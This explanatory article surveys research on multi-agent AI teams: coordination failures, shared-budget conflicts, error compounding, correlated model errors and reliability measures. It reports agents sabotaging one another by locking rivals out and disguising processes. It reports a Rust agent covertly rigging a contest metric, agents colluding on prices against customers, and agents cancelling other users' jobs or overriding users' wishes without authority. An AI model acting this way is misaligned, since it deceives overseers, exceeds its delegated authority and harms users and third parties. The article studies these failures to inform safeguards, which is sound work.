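Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In teams of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while sharing files fairly extensively.

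Some successful pairs in *CooperBench* avoided conflicts by dividing up files or ranges of lines, though such agreements were rare. This prevents overlapping edits, but an agent that never opens a teammate's file can still break an assumption in it, as agent B did with the price cache.

Neither measure is a good indicator of the games' quality, because a team can merge every change and still produce a bad game. All the games were poor. They ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic thinks these models had poor taste in games and needed a good deal of human direction.

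The three prompts produced similar results, but how agents are organised sometimes matters more. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) compared ten agents working as one group with the same ten working as separate teams. On the ProgramLab test, the better arrangement gained up to 13 percentage points, and which one was better depended on the task. A prompt that names a chief executive changes the agents' titles, but it may not change who can edit what, or in which order.

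Anthropic's agents coordinated much more easily when they didn't build on each other's work. In another experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw. If one of them missed a flaw, the others could carry on, whereas a broken map in a game can hold up everyone writing quests for it.

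### When every agent has the same idea

Two people who can't talk to each other often avoid a collision because they think differently, but copies of one model have less of this protection. Agents with the same model, instructions and surrounding software tend to make the same choice even when they have thousands of options. In an early version of the game experiment, all the agents came online at once, and 18 of 30 gave their branch (a separate line of work in Git) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a different experiment, Anthropic asked the agents on a team to build impressive things individually, and more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have told each other their plans, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

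Such collisions waste work when agents choose their own tasks. In one of Mieczkowski and colleagues' runs, three Gemini agents all claimed the first task on the list in the first round. The task was to write a function that rounds numbers for a drawing. One agent planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

The harm is greater when agents compete for a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue that could accept only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in every 20,500. Asking more often improves an agent's chance of being first when a place opens, but when every agent does it, none gains an advantage and the traffic blocks the queue.

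Simple rules can prevent some of these collisions, as the compiler team's text files for claiming tasks did. Agents could also wait a random time before asking again, as computers do on a crowded network. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

When agents think alike, a team also explores fewer ideas, and a majority vote among copies is less informative than it looks. Lattimer and colleagues describe agents that settle into one line of reasoning. They designed a system that deliberately explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. On 23 hard mathematics problems, independent GPT-6.1 Sol agents solved 35 per cent, a team of four solved 57 per cent, and the new system solved 78 per cent. With so few problems, the new system's lead over the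 team of four is only five solutions, but its improvement over independent agents is large.

### Handing over work and acting together

Writing code leaves agents some time to discover a clash and repair it. Other kinds of joint work depend on when each agent acts. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, built a survival game called ALEM to test this. Three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. If one agent acts at time *t* and another at time *t*′, the gap between them is

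Δ*t* = |*t* − *t*′|

When Δ*t*, the time between the agents' actions, is large, the agents barely need to coordinate. For example, one agent collects wood for a pickaxe, and another uses the pickaxe much later. In a handover, Δ*t* is small but not zero, as when one agent starts to mine a rock and a teammate has to finish within a few steps. In a simultaneous task, Δ*t* is zero, so the agents have to agree on a target, reach it, and then act in the same step.

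Most of the 13 models did better on handovers than on simultaneous tasks. On the strictest simultaneous tasks, where agents earned nothing unless they acted together, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 18 per cent of the available reward, and the next best earned 9 per cent. Over the whole game, the models averaged about 6 per cent of the maximum. This understates their ability, because the game contains far more than anyone is likely to finish. Three of the researchers played the hardest version for up to two hours and earned 22 per cent, though they used only 455 of the 10,000 steps allowed.

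A model could be good at the game and still coordinate poorly. In the hardest version, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8 per cent of the reward for ordinary tasks, second to Gemini's 13.8. On tasks that required coordination, it earned 4.2 per cent, while Gemini earned 17.5.

Messages mattered more here than in *CooperBench*. When Tessera and colleagues removed them, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent, while its score on ordinary tasks fell by only about two points. Gemini's agents mostly used messages to choose a target, decide who would act and agree on the timing. Messages gave the programming agents in *CooperBench* similar help in coordinating where to work, but a program can still go wrong in many more ways after that, which may explain why messages mattered less there.

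Mixing different models in a team didn't improve coordination in ALEM, though it might seem a natural remedy for agents that all think alike. Tessera and colleagues tried six mixed teams and compared each with the average score its models got in single-model teams. Every mixed team coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five of the six did slightly better on ordinary tasks. Coordination also varied with which model took which role. A team with Gemini as the warrior and two Gemma models in the other roles scored 5.0 per cent on coordination, compared with 8.6 per cent when Gemini was the miner.

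## What happens when agents serve different people or hold conflicting orders?

Agents that work for different people may share a budget, a calendar or a program without sharing a goal. Most of the failures so far, including conflicting edits, occurred in teams working toward a single result. When goals differ, the group can do badly even if every agent carries out its instructions correctly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the same point about safety, that a group doesn't necessarily have the properties of its members. For example, even if each agent stops when its own user tells it to, there may be no user who can stop them all.

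### Two agents and one budget

Suppose two researchers, Nadia and Omar, each leave an agent in charge of 40 overnight computing jobs. Each job uses 2,000 tokens a minute and takes 900 minutes, so it needs 1.8 million tokens. Together, the 80 jobs need 144 million tokens, but the two researchers share a budget of 100 million. Nadia's jobs supply evidence for a product launch. Omar's are routine checks, and he doesn't mind losing some.

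If both agents let everything run, the jobs use 160,000 tokens a minute and the budget runs out after 625 minutes. By then every job is about 69 per cent complete and none has finished. The same budget could have paid for 55 finished jobs. Counting 2 points for each of Nadia's jobs and 1 for each of Omar's, the possible results are:

| Plan | Nadia's finished jobs | Omar's finished jobs | Points |
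|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents run everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nadia's agent drops 25 jobs | 15 | 40 | 70 |
| Each agent takes half the budget and runs only what fits | 27 | 27 | 81 |
| Omar's agent drops 25 jobs | 40 | 15 | 95 |

Each agent does best for its user if the other agent makes the cuts, but if neither makes cuts, both users get nothing. Omar's agent also can't tell that its jobs matter less than Nadia's until it learns what hers are for.

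### One agent for everyone or one agent each

The example simplifies a scenario from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), in which agents served four users who wanted 288 million tokens in total. The study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's requests, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Only some of the teams could send messages.

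The 77 scenarios belong to four environments. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share a token budget. In the second, four programmers want their changes merged before a release deadline, but there isn't time to test them all. The third is a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient means moving a routine appointment. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a joint meal or trip. The tests included two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), the Sol and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, though not every model was tested in every environment.

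The table gives results for the two Claude models in teams that could send messages. The first two rows give percentages of the value of the best possible plan. The clinic rows give the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they moved.

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
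| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging before a release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, all the facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In the fourth environment, one user made a request that affected the others, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

A coordinator holds all the information and has sole responsibility for the result, and the clinic helps to separate the effects of these two advantages. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the GPT-5.6 Sol team scored 92.8 per cent and its coordinator 96.8. When the facts arrived in several calls, the team fell to 56.9 per cent and the coordinator only to 92.6, so splitting the information caused most of that model's gap. Opus 5's teams trailed by 12 to 14 points either way, so gathering the facts in one place would not have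 closed their gap. The clinic figures may favour the coordinator somewhat, because Paliskara and colleagues kept only scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle at least 80 per cent of the time during development.

Without messages, the budget teams dropped to 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, though, silent teams matched or beat teams that could send messages for four of the five models. With Opus 5, the silent teams reached 81.0 per cent, compared with 69.5 per cent for teams with messages. The clinic agents shared patient notes and a calendar, which probably served much of the same purpose as messages.

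### Stalling, overriding and invented claims

Many agents on the larger budget teams never acted. The share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jobs in this environment start automatically, so when an agent is idle, its user's jobs keep using tokens, as in the example above. Larger teams spent more on jobs that never finished, and this was the factor most closely associated with their lower scores. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not be the only cause.

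Other agents acted too freely. Any agent could cancel any job, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run without the consent of those users' agents. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario because jobs were finally being cut. A coordinator also cuts jobs, but its users have put it in charge of all of them. A score for the whole group doesn't show whether the agent making the cuts had that authority, so it can reward an agent for making a decision that belonged to someone else.

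In the clinic, an agent often had the facts and still didn't book the patient for that day. In one scenario, Dennis takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and rings only to postpone a routine blood test. Later his daughter rings about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has given him metronidazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The team has to connect the two calls and get him seen that day. When facts came in separately, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end for 80 per cent of the patients Opus 5 teams missed. Many of these patients got an appointment on a later day. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care.

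The personal assistants overrode one another's users in 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner on a budget of $92. Darius, who can't eat gluten, left a note asking for two plain side dishes so that more money goes to the others. With those sides, the order comes to $91.90. An assistant that adds the expensive gluten-free dish he declined has overridden him, even if the change is meant to help him.

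An LLM judge also found invented claims about people in 58 per cent of Opus 5 team runs and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Paliskara and colleagues didn't check the judge against human labels, and they don't claim that overriding or invention caused the poor results. The evidence for bad timing as a cause is stronger. The request had reached the inbox of the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of completed team runs, but it was in that agent's context window in only 47 to 67 per cent. The order honoured the request in 56 to 68 per cent of runs where the agent had it in context, and in 19 to 36 per cent of runs where it didn't.

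### A different fix for each environment

Budget teams had no one to set priorities, so the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead helped. With four or eight users, teams whose lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator. That comparison is uneven, because the lead was told to put tokens where they did the most good, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

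Opus 5 agents, with or without a lead, needed only an explicit order of priority to handle the release deadline. Sonnet 5 agents also needed to be told to drop the last change on the list.

Clinic agents were told not to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if another caller supplies it, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5. Both improved rates are above the coordinator's, though again the coordinator didn't get the improved instructions.

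Appointing a lead barely helped the personal assistants. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed team episodes without changes, 45.5 per cent succeeded. Letting only a lead place the order raised this to just 47.4 per cent, because a lead can also order before reading its messages. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 per cent succeeded. For Sonnet 5, the same block raised the success rate from 30.3 to 62.3 per cent.

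Three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, form a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each scenario once with a messaging team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which will limit who can repeat the work.

A single coordinator isn't always realistic, because two rival companies are unlikely to give one agent both sets of private files. The choice may instead be between having an agent negotiate and having the person it would represent do so. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested this with people who bargained in groups over resources. They preferred an AI that only advised them, but the group gained most when the AI negotiated on their behalf, partly because people changed or ignored good proposals. Separate agents can therefore do better than people negotiating with an AI adviser, even if they do worse than one coordinator would.

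### Three agents with incompatible orders

Users who share a budget can usually compromise, but Anthropic also tested orders that made compromise impossible. Three copies of a Claude model had to translate the same Python program, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

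Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They locked one another out, shut down competing programs and disguised their own. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that this might hurt real colleagues, but weighed that against the risk of an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent shut out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest of the models, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce.

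That figure describes how the episodes ended, but in some of them agents had used force earlier. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents won by locking the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic concluded that models that are better at carrying out their plans don't necessarily coordinate better, and can resort to force sooner. Restoring access and apologizing later would not have helped a person who needed the program during the lockout.

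A truce also can't satisfy the users, because at most one of their three orders can be carried out. In many of the successful episodes, the agents left the translation undone, cleaned up, explained the conflict and referred the decision to a human with the authority to make it.

Some Mythos 5 agents agreed among themselves to hold a contest and use the language that performed best. The Rust agent proposed measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and it noted in its reasoning that it should not appear to be shopping for a metric. The other two agents lost and abandoned their users' orders. This counts as a truce, but the agents made a decision that those two users had never delegated to them. The users may have had reasons for their choice that a speed test doesn't measure, such as which language their staff could maintain.

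### Agents that cooperate against their customers

Being more willing to agree isn't always better, as Anthropic's pricing experiment shows. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. Normally, competition in such a market pushes prices down. Suppose the wholesale price is 10, three sellers each charge 16, and 90 customers always buy from the cheapest seller. Each seller makes 30 sales at a profit of 6, or 180 in total. A seller that cuts its price to 15 wins all 90 customers and makes 450. The others then match it, each makes 150, and the undercutting continues until almost no profit is left.

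Anthropic's agents avoided this. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Each agent served its own user well, but the customers, who had no agent in the conversation, paid higher prices.

The agents' tendency to think alike, which helped them in the market, hurt them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Although Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, they all betrayed each other at the same moment.

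### From simulations to agreements between organisations

These experiments are better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often. The users in *Worse Together* were simulated, as Paliskara and colleagues stress, and several were unavailable by design. Darius, for example, tells his assistant not to wait for him. Real colleagues might ask each other what to order. The researchers also built every scenario so that the requests would compete. Anthropic gave its three translators powers over a shared machine that a careful company would restrict. But Anthropic based that experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, and delivery services already let several people's agents add to one group order.

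Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examined what organisations could do about such problems in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They wrote the report for the Australian government's industry department, which published it in August. They interviewed companies and concluded that few deliberately connect their agents across departments, although agents working for different employees may use the same documents, calendars and code. The report lists controls for organisations to choose from and makes no policy recommendations.

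The report's central distinction is who has the power to act. A company that owns every agent can appoint a lead or change everyone's instructions. When the agents belong to different companies, that power has to come from an agreement or from whoever runs the shared platform. The companies may first need to agree on vocabulary. In one example, an order lists a quantity of 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

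Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint in using shared resources won't last, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. They suggest quotas, prices or automatic limits on use. In the example of Nadia and Omar, an equal quota can yield 81 points, compared with 95 under the best plan, and nobody has to compare the value of the two projects. Each agent still has to cut its own list of jobs, because 40 jobs running at once on half the budget would also stop unfinished after 625 minutes.

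Other controls deal with commitments that one side can't undo. The report describes a purchasing agent allowed to spend $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. A final confirmation would have caught this, and a cooling-off period would have given the owner time to cancel. If a dispute follows, the companies need records they can combine, so the report suggests verified identities for agents and a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. It also suggests joint testing, because neither company can run the other's agents.

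Collusion needs outside enforcement more than the other failures do, because the companies whose agents collude usually profit from it. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace should require sellers to monitor their agents and also watch for prices that rise together. Monitoring only messages would miss agents that coordinate through public prices. The report cites a case from before language-model agents, in which German petrol stations adopted pricing software that could not communicate with its rivals. Margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in areas with two or three stations.

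## How do errors spread, and do extra checks stop them?

When one agent makes a mistake, its teammates may build on it. Suppose a subagent working on a market survey finds a company's revenue in yen but reports the same number as dollars. The lead agent receives the figure without the source page, ranks the company first and sends a second subagent to study it in detail. Correcting the figure now means redoing the ranking and throwing away the second subagent's work.

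### A hundred steps at 99 per cent

In the simplest model of how errors build up, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, it gets 100 steps in a row right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Now add a check after every step. If the error rate is *e* and the check catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors, the chance of success becomes

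*P* = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

A check that catches 80 per cent of errors cuts the error rate per step from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which gives a 100-step task about an 82 per cent chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of finishing without an uncaught error. If the check caught half the errors, the chance would be about 61 per cent.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the model to calculate how long a task an agent can complete. If the agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, its success rate falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.8 per cent, 346 steps. Small gains in accuracy, whether from a better AI model or from a check, can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

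The model's assumptions are that errors are equally likely at every step and independent of each other, that a single uncorrected error ruins the task, and that the check never spoils good work. Adding a second check that catches 80 per cent of the errors the first one missed raises the success rate to 96 per cent, but if the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, the rate stays at 82 per cent.

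### Does the error rate stay the same?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best in this part of the study, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would be less than about 95.5 per cent per step, well below its accuracy on the first step.

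Part of the decline came from the conversation getting longer. To find what caused the rest, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, some of them deliberately wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, so errors in this experiment weren't independent. Asking models to verify their answers only partly solved the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the context window did help.

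Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't have this weakness. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. When all the words came in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent success, against 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Looking up a number is much easier than judging a source, so these figures don't apply to research.

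Evidence from more realistic work is harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, plots agents' success against the time a person would need for the same task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. He withdrew the idea in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* draws on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the curve

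*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

*S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *s* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Most agents had a *k* of about 0.6.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve can't settle the question, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at 1 per cent of steps on half its tasks and at 10 per cent on the other half. Over all the tasks, 5.5 per cent of runs fail at the first step. After 50 steps, nearly all the runs still going are on the easy tasks, so the overall failure rate has dropped to about 1.1 per cent, even though the rate on each task hasn't changed.

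Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models. When the request covered twice as many steps, the models did worse on the same first steps every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. This supports giving each subagent a short assignment and only the material it needs, though dividing the work causes the communication losses described earlier.

Most of the successful debates described earlier contained at least one error, so the assumption that every error is fatal also fails. A badly worded search usually wastes only a few tokens, because the agent sees poor results and tries again. But if the lead agent's plan defines the market wrongly, that definition goes out to every subagent, and the team's result can be wrong even if each subagent does its own part perfectly. The 37 per cent figure illustrates how quickly small risks add up, but it is not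 a reliable way to predict how a particular team will do.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

In a widely quoted result, Kim and colleagues found that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. They tested nine models, the newest of them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same average token budget. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent, because the single agents already failed at 53.4 per cent of their tasks. A team that failed at every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

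Kim and colleagues define two measures. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Trace-level amplification is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The last two rows of this table follow from the average success rates:

| | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
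| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Failure rate (single agent: 53.4%) | 63.0% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Team's failure rate ÷ single agent's | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The paper's own figure for the task-level ratio is about 1.1 to 1.3. By either calculation, independent agents did somewhat worse than one agent, and the other teams did about as well as one agent.

The trace-level figure is also odd because independent agents have by far the highest score on a measure of extra work from coordination failures, even though they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. The researchers attribute the score to each agent's mistakes passing unchecked into the combined output. That is a reasonable explanation for why the independent teams did worst, but it doesn't make 17.2 a rate at which mistakes multiply. The measure also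 didn't help predict success once the analysis accounted for the teams' efficiency and other properties.

Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents. The reduction was largest, at 31.4 per cent, in financial analysis, where the answers are numbers in a fixed structure and are easier to verify. Independent teams made 4.6 per cent more errors than single agents. If a check in the 100-step model removed 22.7 per cent of errors, success would rise from 37 to 46 per cent, still far below 82. Centralised teams also failed about as often as single agents, despite making fewer factual errors. Other problems, such as using their limited tokens on messages, may have offset the benefit of checking.

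### Five voters who make the same mistake

Instead of having one agent check another, a team can give several agents the same question and take a vote. If five voters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five voters are each right 80 per cent of the time and always err together, their majority is also right 80 per cent of the time. Copies of a model fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. A vote can remove slips that happen in one run and not in the next, but not a misconception that every copy learned in training. Anthropic warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

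Using different models helps less than it might seem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

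*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine voters and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more voters with the same correlation would not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

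| Questions | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The last row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On questions that some models got wrong, those models picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

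The comparison slightly understates the usefulness of voting, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. The nine models averaged about 67.5 per cent on the first set of sentence pairs, so the vote still did better than a model picked at random. Many of those sentences are also ambiguous enough that people disagree about them, so a model that disagrees with most annotators hasn't necessarily misunderstood the sentence.

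Forecasts of real events show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

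Correlations between pairs don't reveal how often a whole group fails. Take two groups of three models, A, B and C, which answer four questions each:

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once. But the first group has at least one right answer to every question, and the second has none to question 1. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) uses the share of questions that all the models get wrong, β, to set a limit on voting. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than a share 1 − β of the questions.

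Chen measured β for 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with the 2.3 per cent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. All the models also failed on the same 12.7 per cent of graduate-level science questions when these were asked without answer options. When options are given, a weak model sometimes guesses right, so multiple-choice tests probably make groups of models look more diverse than they are on open-ended work.

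### One agent checking another

A reviewer is useful only if it objects when the first agent is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

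Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.26 between their errors, this rises to 8.2 per cent, and with 0.36, to 9.8 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues obtained those two correlations by averaging over same-family pairs and mixed-family pairs among 15 open models. They used a simple classifier to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Both models accepted the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent in mixed pairs. With a second kind of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Choosing a more accurate reviewer therefore seems to matter at least as much as choosing one from another company.

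Their study also includes a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. A tester gives both models the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, the claim that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The test misses a shared error if both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are then consistent. A team could use such pairs on a market survey, where nobody has the right answers, but a low count of shared errors wouldn't show that the agents were reliable.

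Agents can also acquire faults from one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a 2026 incident in which agents copied one another's unsafe conduct on a shared message board. It recommends using a model from a different family to monitor agents. The results on false claims don't refute this advice, because they don't measure whether a monitor would join in misconduct.

The ceiling on voting applies only when a team chooses among answers it already has. A reviewer that runs the program or opens the original document can find an answer none of the agents gave. In Anthropic's test with a lying scout, the listener could detect the lies because the honest scouts had observed some of the same facts. A second agent that reads only the first agent's summary has no observations of its own to check it against.

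Counting checks is of little use for judging their quality. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines coverage as the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines, and notes that this doesn't measure whether the checks were sound. The ChatDev review that only confirmed that a chess program compiled would count as a completed check.

### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether a team can be trusted with the same job every week. For that, researchers use pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a task. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that it succeeds on at least one of them. If an agent has succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimates are

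pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Say an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. There are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47 per cent. Since there were only two failures, any three runs include a success, and pass@3 is 100 per cent. A developer who can test each result and keep the best cares about the second number. A customer whose refund depends on one attempt cares about the first.

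The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, while another has an 80 per cent chance of solving each task. Both average 80 per cent, but pass^3 is 80 per cent for the first and 51 per cent for the second. The first agent is easier to work with, because its user can learn which two tasks to do by hand.

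*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding always was enormous for some models:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Success on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |

Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5 per cent of tasks on all 20 attempts, the highest rate. GPT-6 Astra was close behind at 46.9 per cent, although it ranked only fifth by average success, at 58.3 per cent. Most of its successes must come from tasks it solves nearly every time, because a 58.3 per cent chance on every task would almost never produce 20 successes in a row.

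Consistency also depends on how clear the request is. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on all three attempts at 80 per cent of the basic tasks but only 46 per cent of those that required resolving an ambiguity. Models can be inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find elementary. The models could solve nearly all of them within several tries, but they often failed on a repeat or after a small change in the wording.

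In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, by which they mean limited harm when something goes wrong. They score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. For example, in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks in one category, which would give it a consistency score of 1 on those tasks. Across the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose much faster.

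### Keeping a long run alive

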